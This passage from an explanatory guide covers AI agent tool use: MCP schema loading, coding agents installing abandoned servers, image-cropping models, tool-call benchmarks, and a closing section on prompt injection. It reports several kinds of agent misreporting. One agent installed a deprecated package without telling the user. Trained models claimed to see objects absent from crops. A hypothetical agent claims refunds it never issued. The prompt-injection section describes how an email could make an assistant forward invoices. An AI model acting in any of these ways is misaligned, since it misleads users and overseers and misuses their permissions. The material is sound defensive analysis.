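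The guide recommends loading every schema only while the schemas take up a small share of the context, such as 1% to 5%. If a model has a 200,000-token context and each schema takes 150 tokens, 1% is 2,000 tokens, or 13 tools, and 5% is 10,000 tokens, or 66 tools. A user who connects ten servers with 20 tools each would have 30,000 tokens of schemas, or 15% of the context.

Above the limit, the host still fetches the full list but keeps it out of the context and gives the model a `search_tools` tool instead. To file a bug report, the model might search for "create ticket" and get back a few tool names with one-line descriptions. It then requests the full schema for the most promising tool and calls that tool. The search can match words, as BM25 does, or compare numerical representations of meaning, so that "ticket" also finds "issue". A small language model can also choose the tools, which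 usually works well but costs more.

The guide's only figure for the saving is Anthropic's rough estimate from 2025. The Gorilla results are a reason to check accuracy as well as token use, because a weak search lowered the accuracy of the models it was supposed to help. However, Patil and colleagues gave the model only one document, while `search_tools` can return several candidates and the model can search again if none fits. This should prevent some of the errors, as long as the model does search again when the first results are wrong.

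The Agentic AI Foundation notes in its account of a system at Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service, that each search also adds a round trip, which takes time, so tools needed in every session are probably better loaded at the start. The system groups its tools into categories, which people have to maintain because agents have trouble choosing between overlapping ones. It also relied on the session number that the July revision removed. Under the new rules, a server can't change its list of tools in response to earlier requests on the same connection. A system that reveals tools gradually in this way would therefore need a different design, though search inside the host still works.

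Loading schemas partway through a conversation can even require more processing than it saves. The schemas normally come near the beginning of the context, so if the host inserts a new one there, the service can't reuse its earlier processing of anything that follows. The guide therefore suggests adding new schemas at the end, or making every call through one general tool whose schema never changes. The July revision helps by recommending that servers always list their tools in the same order.

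### The argument over MCP

Critics of MCP argue that agents that can run code often don't need the protocol. A command-line program can print its instructions when the agent asks for them, so they don't have to be in the context from the start. Willison stopped using MCP with coding agents for similar reasons. Cloudflare's Varda and Pai objected only to calling MCP tools one at a time, and still used the protocol to make the connections.

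*MCP Doesn't Have a Context Problem* attributes the problem to the way hosts load tools rather than to the protocol itself. It cites mcp-cli, a program by the developer Phil Schmid that reportedly cut token use by a factor of 85 by letting an agent look up MCP tools through shell commands. It also describes an experimental extension with three ways to load tools gradually without abandoning MCP. The post calls "MCP vs CLI" (command-line interface) the wrong question because agents already use both.

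This is a good answer to the complaint about context. An 85-fold reduction shows that a host can connect to MCP servers without loading all their schemas, although it doesn't show that the agent completes more tasks. The answer is weaker for the complaint that MCP is an unnecessary layer. A company whose agent uses five familiar services can write five schemas and call the APIs directly, so it gains little from a protocol for discovering tools. The developers of an application like Claude Desktop can't do that, because they don't know which services their users will connect. For many of those users, the agent also has no command line to use.

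Cloudflare's position suggests that the two sides are closer than the slogans imply. The company supported the July revision from the day it came out, and one of its product directors praised it for making agent infrastructure "work like the rest of the web". Removing sessions addressed a real difficulty in running large MCP services, but it did not reduce the number of schemas, which the host still has to handle. The praise in the release post comes from companies that sell MCP products or run MCP servers, so it is better evidence that they intend to keep using the protocol than that it suits every agent.

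### Coding agents that install abandoned servers

Developers increasingly leave it to coding agents to install the MCP servers that run on their computers. The security company Glow examined transcripts of coding sessions and found agents installing abandoned servers. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* describes a typical case, in which a developer asks for "a GitHub MCP" without naming a package and the agent installs an old example server from Anthropic instead of the one GitHub maintains.

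Glow's research arm looked only at sessions in which an agent installed or suggested an abandoned server. In 98% of them, the agent had apparently taken the package name from the model's training data. In the other 2%, the user had asked for the old package by name. These figures don't measure how often installations go wrong, and Help Net Security doesn't give the number of sessions. The problem appeared in several coding tools and with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, so a fault in one product is an unlikely explanation.

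The likely cause is outdated training data. Anthropic announced ready-made servers for GitHub and for Puppeteer, a program that controls a web browser, when it launched MCP in 2024, so their names had plenty of time to spread through the web pages that models train on. The maintainers archived the servers in May 2025, but the older pages still recommend them. Gorilla raised concerns about models inventing APIs, but here the package exists and installs normally, so no error message reveals the mistake.

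Glow found four serious security flaws in the old servers. The worst is in the Puppeteer server, where instructions planted in a web page could lead an agent to run any command on the computer. A developer who approved only web browsing would have unknowingly allowed these commands too. The maintainers told Glow that they would not fix the flaws because the project had ended. Nobody has reported an attack that used the flaws.

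The abandoned packages have had more than 17.3 million downloads since July 2025, though many of these may come from existing set-ups rather than new choices by agents. The old GitHub server alone was downloaded 185,239 times in one week. Its owners can't remove it, because npm, the public library that distributes it, lets owners withdraw a package only if it has had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week.

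In one session, the agent looked up a package before installing it, received a notice that the package was deprecated, and installed it anyway without telling the user. A check in the harness would be more dependable than relying on the agent, since ordinary software can block any package marked as deprecated, whatever the model has written. Glow researcher Nadav Claude Cohen recommends such checks, which many harnesses already allow. Security companies like his would be among the suppliers, but the advice is sound. However, the check will miss packages whose owners never marked them as deprecated. When Glow reported the flaws, the maintainers said only that they would look into marking the old packages.

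## Image tools for models that can see

Multimodal models can see what a photograph contains without a captioning tool, but many still use tools to crop, rotate, measure or draw on pictures. In Visual ChatGPT, such a tool returned a file name. Now the harness puts the new picture itself into the context, so the model can look at it before deciding what to do next.

### What multimodal models replaced

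In 2023, visual programs and multimodal models performed about equally well. When Khandelwal and colleagues gave ViperGPT its full set of functions, it scored 44.0% on GQA and 37.2% on OK-VQA. BLIP-2 alone scored 41.9% and 40.8%.

A year later the programs were far behind. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Sketchpad*, tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, both alone and inside VisProg. To make the comparison fair, they used GPT-4o as both VisProg's language model and its question-answering module. The last column of the table gives the results for their own system.

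| Test | GPT-4o alone | Inside VisProg | With Visual Sketchpad |
|---|---|---|---|
| V* (small objects in large pictures) | 66.0% | 32.4% | 80.3% |
| MMVP (details that vision models tend to miss) | 85.3% | 17.3% | 86.3% |
| Which of two points is nearer | 71.8% | 46.8% | 83.9% |
| Spatial relations | 72.0% | 37.8% | 81.1% |

Hu and colleagues suggest that VisProg's vision modules made mistakes and the programs passed them on. GPT-4o could have avoided some of these by looking at the picture, but VisProg's programs fixed every step in advance. The other modules were still VisProg's own, so the scores are stronger evidence against VisProg than against programs in general.

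### Why a model crops a picture it already has

Suppose a user photographs a street at 4000 by 3000 pixels and asks a model to read a small sign that covers 80 by 24 pixels. If the service reduces the photograph to 1000 by 750 before the model receives it, the sign shrinks to 20 by 6 pixels, which is too small to read.

The harness still has the original file. The model can write a call with the coordinates of a region around the sign, and the harness cuts out that region, 400 by 300 pixels, and enlarges it to 1000 by 750. The sign now measures 200 by 60. Enlarging adds no detail, so the improvement comes from cropping the original, where the sign covers 80 by 24 pixels. If the harness had cropped the reduced copy, the model would have received a larger, blurry version of the same 20 by 6 pixels.

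Cropping can also help when the model already has the picture at full size. Wei, He and colleagues (2026), in *Zooming without Zooming*, explain that a small detail can get lost among the thousands of tokens representing the rest of the picture. They wrote 845 questions about such details with the help of other models, and asked each one twice, once with the whole picture and once with only the part that held the answer. GPT-5.1 scored 47.2% with the whole picture and 70.1% with the crop. Across eight models, the average rose from 50.0% to 71.1%.

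For a commercial model like GPT-5.1, some of the gain may come from restored resolution, and the test doesn't isolate that effect. The researchers also supplied the right crop, which an agent would have to find itself, so real gains should be smaller. Counting remained difficult even with the crop, at 55.9% on average.

### Visual Sketchpad

Visual Sketchpad needs no training. It follows ReAct's pattern, but the model acts by writing Python that calls functions described in the prompt, as in ViperGPT. A function named `display` adds the resulting picture to the model's context.

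Some of the functions run vision models that draw numbered boxes around objects, mark their outlines in colour or estimate depth. Another searches for a small object by sliding a window across the picture and returns the parts where a detector found the object. The window is a third of the picture's width and height and moves by two ninths at a time, so it covers the picture in 16 positions. To work out whether some cookies are stacked on top of others, the model can request a depth map and look at it, whereas MM-REACT would have had to describe the map in words.

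With tools, GPT-4o scored 14.3 points higher on V* than it did without them, but only 1.0 point higher on MMVP. These gains include what the specialist vision models contributed. GPT-4o can in principle notice a box around the wrong object and try something else, but Hu and colleagues found that most errors came from the specialist models or from simple misreadings of a picture, and few from the plan.

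Drawing also helped with some problems that contained no photograph. In one test, the model must work out how much can flow between two points in a network, given the capacity of each link. Drawing the network raised GPT-4o's score from 25.0% to 66.3%, though a standard program can calculate the flow exactly and is probably a better tool. In another test, the model must decide whether functions are symmetrical. Plotting them raised GPT-4o's score from 84.4% to 94.7% but lowered that of GPT-4 Turbo, an earlier model, from 80.5% to 71.5%.

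For geometry problems, the model added lines to a diagram by editing the Python code that produced it. The researchers supplied that code, which wouldn't be available for a photograph of a textbook page. Even with this code, GPT-4o's score rose only from 62.5% to 66.7%.

### Image tools in commercial models

OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025) introduced two models, o3 and o4-mini, that crop, rotate and zoom in on pictures as part of their reasoning. OpenAI trained them to do this without separate vision models. In OpenAI's example, a user uploads a photograph of a notebook and asks what is written in it. The model finds that the writing is upside down, rotates the picture, crops the relevant part and reads a reminder to finish a roadmap.

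The o3 model scored 95.7% on V*, nearly 30 points more than GPT-4o in the Sketchpad experiment. The whole difference can't be attributed to image tools, because o3 was also newer and reasoned for longer before answering. OpenAI attributes significant gains to thinking with images, but it compares the new models with their predecessors, which doesn't isolate the effect of the tools. It also acknowledges that the models sometimes make unnecessary tool calls, misread an image after cropping it sensibly, or give different answers when they attempt the same problem again.

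Doshi (2026), a product manager at Google DeepMind, makes a more direct comparison in *Introducing Agentic Vision in Gemini 3 Flash*. He reports that letting the model run code improved its results by 5–10% on most vision benchmarks, but doesn't say whether these are percentage points. The model writes Python to change or analyse a picture, and the harness adds the new picture to the context. When the feature launched in January 2026, Gemini 3 Flash could decide for itself when to zoom in, but users had to prompt it to rotate a picture or do calculations based on it.

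Code also lets the model mark and measure things. When a user asks how many fingers a hand has, Gemini can draw a numbered box around each finger and check the result before answering. The model chooses where to draw the boxes and can miss a finger, so Doshi's description of this as "pixel-perfect" is too generous. Google's *Agentic vision*, a guide for developers of robots, gives examples of reading instruments and measuring liquids. To read a pressure gauge, a program might crop the dial and calculate the value from the positions of the needle and the scale marks, but the reading would still be wrong if the model misjudged the needle's position.

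### Training a model to zoom

*DeepEyes* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to teach an open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to zoom in on parts of an image. The model writes the coordinates of a region, and the harness crops the image to that region and adds the crop to the context. The model can then answer or request another crop.

At first the model was reluctant to zoom in, and often chose poor regions when it did. The researchers therefore gave it a bonus for using the tool. The total reward for an attempt is

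*R* = *R*(accuracy) + *R*(format) + *R*(tool),

where the last term counts only if the answer is correct and the model has cropped the picture at least once. They also removed questions that the untrained model always or never answered correctly. From the questions about small details, they kept only those that it could answer when given the right region.

DeepEyes scored 90.1% on V*, compared with 71.2% for the original model. On HR-Bench 8K, a test with very large pictures, it scored 72.6% against 65.3%. But the original model had neither the training nor the tool, so these figures don't separate their effects. Wei and colleagues later tested the trained model with the tool switched on and off. Their V* scores differ from those of Zheng and colleagues, probably because the two groups ran the test differently.

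| Test | Original model, no tool | DeepEyes, tool off | DeepEyes, tool on |
|---|---|---|---|
| V* | 78.5% | 81.2% | 85.6% |
| HR-Bench 4K | 71.6% | 74.6% | 75.1% |
| HR-Bench 8K | 67.9% | 69.9% | 72.6% |

DeepEyes gained an average of 5.1 points over the original model with the tool on and 2.6 with it off, so about half of the improvement didn't require the tool. Thyme, another open model trained to use image tools, scored slightly higher on V* without them (82.7%) than with them (82.2%).

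Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, followed this process through training. They trained Qwen2.5-VL and the newer Qwen3-VL with a cropping tool, rewarding only correct answers, and tested each model 21 times with the tool on and off. At any point in training,

change in accuracy with the tool = change without the tool + change in the tool's advantage.

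Changes in the tool's advantage made up 30% of the summed size of all changes over the whole of training for Qwen2.5-VL, and 22% for Qwen3-VL. Qwen3-VL's tool advantage shrank as the model got better without the tool, so its 22% was not a gain.

In a second experiment, which gives stronger evidence, Ma and colleagues repeated the training without the tool, then compared the models' accuracy when none could crop. Qwen2.5-VL scored 64.4% after training without the tool and 63.6% after training with it. Qwen3-VL scored 67.8% and 68.1%, respectively. Most of what the models learned therefore came from practising on the questions.

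The tool could still be useful. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen3-VL scored 61.2% with the tool and 53.0% without it, because its developers had already taught it to crop. Qwen2.5-VL had not been taught to crop, and the tool lowered its score from 48.4% to 42.2%. Reinforcement learning mostly reduced this kind of harm and did little to help the models solve the hardest questions by cropping. Of 99 examined questions that Qwen2.5-VL used the tool on but still got wrong after training, it had cropped the wrong region in 52. In another 37, the crop contained the answer, but the model gave a different one.

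### Models that ignore the crop

A correct answer after a crop doesn't mean that the model used the crop. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, tested this on V* by secretly replacing the model's first crop with either a crop centred on the target object or a random part of the picture without the object.

DeepEyes claimed to see the object in 98.8% of the crops that didn't contain it. PixelReasoner, another model trained to zoom, did so in 56.9%. CodeV made this mistake in only 0.7%, but it denied seeing the object in 87.9% of the crops that did contain it. CodeV's developers had rewarded it for cropping the right region, which evidently didn't teach it to report what was there.

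All three models used tools on more than 94% of questions, although zooming improved their scores by at most 3.0 points and sometimes lowered them. Zhao and colleagues found that DeepEyes did worse on V* with the tool on, while Wei and colleagues found that it did 4.4 points better. The tool's benefit is therefore uncertain, but the results with replaced crops are good evidence that DeepEyes often made little use of what the tool returned. Its record of crops is also a poor explanation of its answers, because it can show a user a crop and then answer from the whole picture. In VisProg, the program had to compute the answer from the recorded values.

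Zhao and colleagues blame training questions that the model can answer without zooming. When they repeated DeepEyes's training, the model's accuracy on V* without the tool rose from 71.9% to 83.3%, while the rate at which it claimed to see objects in crops that lacked them rose from 51.7% to 100%. The bonus in DeepEyes's reward may have made this worse, since even a crop of empty sky earns the bonus if the final answer is right. Zheng and colleagues had tried to select questions for which zooming was useful, but they judged this using the model before training, and it later learned to answer many of those questions without zooming.

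The proposed remedy is to keep checking whether the crop still helps as the model improves. The researchers' own model, FaithTwI, trains on a question only if supplying the correct crop raises its current accuracy by at least a set amount. If it answers a question correctly in two out of eight attempts with the whole picture and in seven with the crop added, the question is worth using. If it later gets seven right with the whole picture alone, the crop no longer adds much and training moves on to other questions. A separate reward encourages the model to answer without the tool when it can do so reliably.

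FaithTwI correctly identified whether the object was present in 94.5% of the replaced crops, compared with 70.8% for PixelReasoner. It scored 90.1% on V*, up from 78.5% for its base model. It was less reliable with crops it had selected itself, reporting the object as present in 18.2% of those that missed it.

### Training the skill back into the model

If much of the benefit remains when the tool is off, developers could train models directly to do well without it. Wei and colleagues had large models write questions about small regions of pictures and answer them from enlarged crops. They kept the questions whose answers the large models agreed on, then trained smaller models to answer them from the whole picture. During training, a box drawn on the picture marked the relevant region, but in the tests the trained models had no box and couldn't crop.

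Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 76.5% on four tests without tools and 79.1% with its official image tools. After the new training, it averaged 81.9% without tools and ran about ten times as fast as models that used tools. But the training gave it practice on 74,000 questions that the earlier version with tools didn't have, so a fairer test of the tools would give them to the newly trained model too. The trained model also kept some of the original weakness, scoring 58.1% on the researchers' 845 questions when shown the whole picture and 73.4% when shown the right crop.

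Wei and colleagues argue that tools are essential when they bring in information the model doesn't have, as a web search does. They think models can usually learn to do without cropping, rotating or flipping, because these actions only rearrange what is already in the picture. That argument depends on the model having received the whole picture at full resolution. In the street photograph, the service had reduced the sign to 20 by 6 pixels before the model received it. Training might help the model guess what such a sign usually says, but it would still have to request a crop from the original file to read this one.

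## How reliably models use tools

A model can make a valid tool call and then fail to use the result, for example by requesting a crop of an image and then answering from the whole image. Tool use can also fail at several other points, and the harness can detect only some of these failures. The examples below involve a hypothetical shop assistant with tools to look up, cancel and refund orders.

| Failure | Example | Can the harness detect it? |
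|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | A customer wants a refund for a broken lamp, and the model calls `cancel_order` | Only if the shop's software refuses the cancellation |
| Needless call | The customer says thank you, and the model looks up the order again | No, because the call is valid |
| Missing call | The customer asks for refunds on two orders, and the model refunds one | No |
| Invented tool or argument | The model calls `instant_refund`, which doesn't exist, or makes up an order number | Yes for the tool, but for the number only if no such order exists |
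| Wrong value in the right format | The model refunds $45 instead of $54 | Only if a rule compares the refund with the order |
| Misread result | The tool returns "refund awaiting approval", and the model says the money is on its way | No |
| False claim | The model says it has issued the refund but never called the tool | Only by comparing the reply with the record of calls |

An incomplete request can lead a model to invent an argument. If a customer writes "refund my order" and the schema requires an order number, the model should look up the number or ask for it, but it may make up a plausible one instead. Constrained decoding can't prevent this, because the made-up number has the right format. The shop's software may reject the number, but if it belongs to another order, the software will refund that order.

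### Missed calls and needless calls

*PluginEval* (Xu, Julius and colleagues, 2026) measured how often several of these failures occur. It gave five models 3,000 requests in Chinese, covering 63 tools. Of these requests, 2,500 needed at least one call, and the other 500 looked as if they might need a particular tool but didn't. A request counted as completed only if the model called every required tool with the right arguments. GPT-5.2 compared the arguments with reference answers, and three human reviewers each agreed with 94–97% of its verdicts in a sample.

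| Model | Completed (of 2,500) | Missed a required tool (of 2,500) | Wrong arguments (of 2,500) | Needless call (of 500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.6% | 14.0% | 18.5% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.0% | 17.7% | 17.4% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62.9% | 18.3% | 18.8% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 54.8% | 24.3% | 20.9% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2% | 33.7% | 17.1% | 33.2% |

GPT-5.4 made the fewest argument errors but came last overall, because it missed a required tool in a third of the requests that needed one. Claude Opus 4.6 missed the fewest tools but often called one when it shouldn't have. A developer might accept needless calls from an agent that only searches, since they waste a little time and money, but not from one that issues refunds. The figures don't distinguish calling the wrong tool from calling none, because in both cases the model has missed the right one.

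The most common argument errors for all five models involved time and occurred in 8–10% of the requests that needed a tool. For example, the judge marks a call wrong if the user asks about Friday and the model supplies a range from Friday to Sunday.

Xu and colleagues deliberately made some requests harder, so these rates aren't estimates for everyday use. They classed a request that needed no tool as hard only if a reference model got it wrong every time. When they changed the mix from 40% easy and 20% hard to 60% easy and 10% hard, GPT-5.4's rate of needless calls fell from 33.2% to 4.2%, and its completion rate rose from 49.2% to 70.4%. No model completed more than 10.8% of the hard requests that needed a tool.

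### Valid calls with wrong values

*Getting the Parameters Right* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, August 2026) isolated argument errors by telling each model which tool to call. The model received the user's request, the tool's schema and the results of earlier calls, and only had to fill in the arguments. The paper's test, ParamBench, has 1,022 cases based on 81 APIs for managing cloud networks. A fixed rule sorts the cases into five levels of difficulty. Cases are harder if the arguments contain lists within lists, if one argument determines which others are required, or if values have to come from earlier results. The researchers set aside 729 cases for training and tested the models on the remaining 293, which use different APIs.

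In one of the hardest cases, the user wants performance figures for a slow database from 03:00 to 09:00 Beijing time. The model has to copy the database's identifier from an earlier result, turn the requested measurements into codes such as `DB_SlowLogs`, and convert the times to UTC, which is eight hours behind, so the period starts at 19:00 the previous day. If the model writes 03:00 UTC instead, the call is still valid but returns figures for the wrong six hours.

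With three worked examples in the prompt, GPT-5.4 got every argument right in 41.3% of cases, Qwen-3.6-Plus in 39.2%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 38.9% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 34.5%. GPT-5.4 scored 80.9% on a more lenient measure that gives credit for each correct argument. But a real service receives the whole call, so one wrong value may make the result useless.

In an initial check of seven leading models, 2.1% of the failed calls broke the schema. If the same proportion holds elsewhere, guaranteeing that calls follow the schema would prevent only about one in fifty failures. Yu and colleagues report that models frequently took the wrong field from an earlier result, or the wrong item from a list. Such a value may cause no error, just as a real file name for the wrong picture may cause none in Visual ChatGPT.

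Some of the measured failures may come from errors in the answer key. Software generated the hardest cases from the schemas, and the checks Yu and colleagues describe for them cover only structure, such as whether the required fields are present. Those checks would not catch a wrong reference value. The test also covers only cloud networking, where arguments are probably more complicated than in most consumer services.

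### How benchmarks score tool use

Several scores in earlier sections come from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. Its main method, which Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, parses each call into a syntax tree, a structured representation of the function and its arguments, and compares the tree with a reference answer. According to *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026), this method allows differences in formatting and argument order but requires the right data types. A weather call can therefore give `units` before `location`, but a flight booking fails if it gives the number of passengers as text.

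The leaderboard also runs some calls and checks what they return. In multi-turn conversations, it compares the state of a simulated system with the expected state after each turn. The version that Zhang and colleagues used for LoopTool has 4,951 cases, including 1,000 of these conversations.

*Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) describes a model that called the function `lawsuit_search` when asked to "Find out about traffic laws in Texas," one of the leaderboard's requests that need no call. The paper compares three models trained on different data, which made needless calls on 17, 11 and 6 of 240 such requests. In each needless call, the function's name or arguments overlapped with the request.

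In August 2026 Xu and colleagues reported accuracy on the Berkeley test of 74.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, 74.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 73.7% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 68.6% for GPT-5.4. These figures come from their own run of the test under its protocol, not from the official leaderboard. Scores can depend heavily on the set-up, and a low one can reflect a mismatch between a model and the testing software. When Yu and colleagues tested how well models filled in arguments on Berkeley cases, GPT-5.4 scored 5.7% without worked examples, because software couldn't parse its calls, and 61.6% with three examples. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) describes running the test with parsers suited to particular models.

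#### Checking the database after a conversation

An agent can write several correct calls and still fail the task. Hu and colleagues describe a shift from tests of individual calls to tests of whole tasks. Tau-bench, released in 2024 by a group that included ReAct's lead author, is one of the best-known whole-task tests. A language model plays a customer, and the agent has to help the customer while following the company's written rules. At the end, software checks whether the database is in the expected state. The agent can word its replies freely, but it gets no credit for promising a refund it never issues. In the successor, τ²-Bench, the score can also depend on which actions the agent took and what it told the customer.

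A database check can still give the wrong verdict. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), three experts reviewed the records of 496 tasks from four benchmarks and disagreed with the official verdict on 92 (18.5%).

| Benchmark | Tasks reviewed | Disputed verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 112 | 11 (9.8%) |
| MCP-Atlas | 89 | 12 (13.5%) |
| Berkeley leaderboard, version 4 | 200 | 40 (20.0%) |
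| LiveMCPBench | 95 | 29 (30.5%) |

In one disputed τ²-Bench task, a customer cancels two flight reservations and asks for the total cost of any other upcoming flights. The remaining two cost $402 and $306, and the agent correctly answered $708. The grading software marked the agent as failing because its reply didn't contain "1628", a total that included the reservations the customer was cancelling. In another task, a customer wanted to return two orders, and the agent transferred the conversation to a person without calling the return tool. The agent passed because the expected database was unchanged and no other check required the return.

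Eight of the 11 disputed τ²-Bench verdicts were wrongful failures and three were wrongful passes. Correcting them would raise the agent's score by five tasks out of 112, or 4.5 percentage points. On the Berkeley test, some agents failed because of a difference in punctuation or in a part of the simulated system unrelated to the request.

Vaghasiya and colleagues have a motive to find faults in other benchmarks, because they offer their own. They also list the flight example under the retail part of τ²-Bench, which suggests some carelessness. But the arithmetic in that example is easy to check, and the official answer is clearly wrong. Their review covered one model per benchmark, so it doesn't show whether correcting the verdicts would change the ranking of models.

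#### Tests with real MCP servers

LiveMCPBench tests agents on 95 tasks using tools from real MCP servers. A task can have many acceptable solutions, so a language model judges the results. For each task, the standard scoring software first prompts the judge to list key points, then prompts it to check whether the agent's work satisfies them. The list can change between scoring runs, so the same work may not always get the same result.

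In July 2026, Vaghasiya and colleagues reported running the whole benchmark 23 times with the same model, MiniMax-M2.7. The average score was 69.4%, but individual runs ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. A lead of three or four points in a single run is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another. The agent also behaved differently each time, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the variation came from the judge.

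The small number of tasks adds to the problem. If an agent had an independent 69.4% chance of passing each of the 95 tasks, its score would have a standard deviation of 4.7 points even if the judge never made a mistake. Averaging several runs reduces this variation, but the average doesn't show how often the agent passes a task in one run and fails it in the next.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

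Tau-bench's developers proposed a measure of consistency called pass^k, the chance that *k* attempts at the same task all succeed. Suppose an agent attempts a task *n* times and succeeds *c* times. The estimate is

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. The formula gives the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain no failure. A benchmark then averages this figure over its tasks.

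If an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 trials, its estimated chance of succeeding in one attempt is 6/8, or 0.75. The 8 trials contain C(8, 4) = 70 possible groups of four, of which C(6, 4) = 15 contain only successes, so the estimated chance that four attempts all succeed is 15/70, or about 0.21. Raising 0.75 to the fourth power gives 0.32, but with so few trials that method gives too high an estimate on average.

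The similar-looking pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Its estimate is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*). The agent failed only twice in eight trials, so any four trials include a success and pass@4 is 1, while pass^4 is 0.21. A programmer who can test four versions of a program and keep one that works may reasonably use pass@k. For an agent that deals with customers, pass^k is usually more relevant, because a correct refund for one customer doesn't make up for a wrong refund for another.

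Two agents with the same average success rate can differ in consistency. Suppose one agent always completes three tasks out of four and always fails the other, while a second agent has a 75% chance of completing each task. Both average 75%, but their pass^4, the chance of completing a task on all four attempts, is 0.75 for the first and about 0.32 for the second. The first agent is easier to use safely, since a developer can find the task it can't do and give that task to a person.

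Scoring errors affect pass^k more than they do an average. If an agent always succeeds but a judge wrongly fails 10% of its attempts at random, its average score is 90% and its pass^4 is 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

### Fifty steps in a row

The chance of completing a long task falls in the same way. If each step of a 50-step task independently has a 98% chance of being right, the chance that all 50 are right is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. At 99% per step, it is 61%. To complete 90% of such tasks, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.8% of the time.

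Real agents can do better because they can notice and repair some of their mistakes. If an agent repairs half of its errors, only 1% of its steps leave an unrepaired error, and its success rate on the 50-step task rises from 36% to 61%. If it repairs nine errors in ten, the rate rises to 90%. But the agent needs some sign that it has made a mistake, and a report for the wrong six hours may give no sign because it looks the same as a correct one.

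Errors also tend to occur together. Suppose an agent misunderstands 2% of its tasks, gets every step of those tasks wrong, and makes no other errors. It gets 98% of its steps right on average, but it completes 98% of its tasks instead of the 36% expected if errors were independent. Most agents probably fall between these two extremes. Some requests confuse a model throughout, and an early mistake, such as a wrong customer number, can spoil every call that uses it.

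Average accuracy per step is a poor guide to success on long tasks, and can make an agent look better or worse than it is. Retrying also helps less when errors are correlated. A second attempt may succeed if the first failed by chance, but a model that misinterpreted the request is likely to do so again.

### Helping models correct their calls

Cui, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists*, tested whether a model can correct a tool call before it runs. Their prompt begins with a list of eight common errors, including a wrong tool name, a missing argument, an argument of the wrong type and an extra argument. After the model writes a call, it receives a second list for that tool, with examples of faulty calls and how to fix them. The model then rewrites the call.

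They tested this on five sets of requests, using a score that penalises both missing and surplus tool names and arguments. The average for Llama3-8B, a small open model, rose from 48.3% to 65.5%. GPT-4-Turbo's rose only from 77.9% to 79.1%.

Nearly half of Llama3-8B's average gain came from one set, Nexus Raven, where its score rose from 17.4% to 58.3%. Asking the model to reason step by step was enough to raise that score to 52.2%, so the checklist accounts for only part of the increase. Some of the improvement may also come from giving the model a second attempt, which the other methods in the comparison did not allow.

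GPT-4-Turbo's gain may be small because of what the lists cover. Most of the eight errors concern the form of a call, and none is just a plausible but wrong value. If stronger models already get the form right, as the ParamBench results suggest, such a checklist has little left to correct.

Yu and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the numbers in one layer of the model just before it writes a value and predicts whether the value will be right. Given one correct value and one wrong one, the probe would rank the correct value higher 98.6% of the time, compared with 91.4% for the probabilities the model assigns to its own tokens.

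Yu and colleagues used the probe during training to select which of the model's own answers it would learn from. After training, they had the model write several versions of each call and used the probe to help choose among them. On ParamBench, Qwen3-8B initially got 14.7% of calls fully correct, and 23.0% after ordinary training on correct answers. Adding the answers selected by the probe raised this to 28.7%, and choosing among several calls raised it to 33.1%. Yu and colleagues describe this as the level of the leading models, which slightly overstates the result because all four leading models scored higher with three examples in the prompt.

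Across five open models and seven tests, ordinary training raised the average score from 19.7% to 51.6%, largely because the untrained models often couldn't write a well-formed set of arguments. Training with the probe's help raised it to 59.6%. The probe works poorly outside the data it was trained on. On another test, it ranked the correct value higher only 77.0% of the time, so each new field needs its own probe and checked answers.

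Developers who use a model through a commercial service usually can't read its internal numbers. They can have the harness read back each record after a change and compare it with the user's request, but this detects a wrong refund only after it has been paid.

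## Hostile instructions in what the model reads

Agents read web pages, emails and files written by strangers, who can put instructions in them. Planting instructions this way to make a model act against its user's wishes is called prompt injection.

The attack works because a model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and every tool result as one sequence of tokens. The chat template marks where a tool result begins and ends, and training can teach the model to give that text less authority. This makes the model less likely to obey instructions in a tool result, but it still can, because the markers are also just tokens. Databases have a similar weakness because text typed into a web form can run as a command. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the typed text separately, so the database never runs the text. A language model has no separate input for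 data. The Google Chrome team concludes, in guidance quoted in Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns*, that safety cannot be guaranteed inside the model itself.

An agent also has permissions that the attacker lacks, such as opening the user's inbox or spending the user's money. An attacker who influences the model can use those permissions without stealing a password.

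### An email that asks for other emails

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise this morning's emails. The assistant has tools that list messages, read them and send new ones. The model calls the reading tool, and the harness adds the text of each message to the context. In one message, a stranger asks the assistant to forward the user's recent invoices to an outside address.

The context now contains two requests, one from the user and one from the stranger. The model may well write the summary, perhaps with a warning about the odd message, but it may instead write a call that sends the invoices. The call's tool name and arguments are valid, so constrained decoding doesn't prevent it, and nothing in the call shows that the stranger requested it. The harness runs the call with the user's login, and the mail server delivers the message like any other. The model can then write the summary,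 and the user may notice nothing wrong.

### How the attack developed

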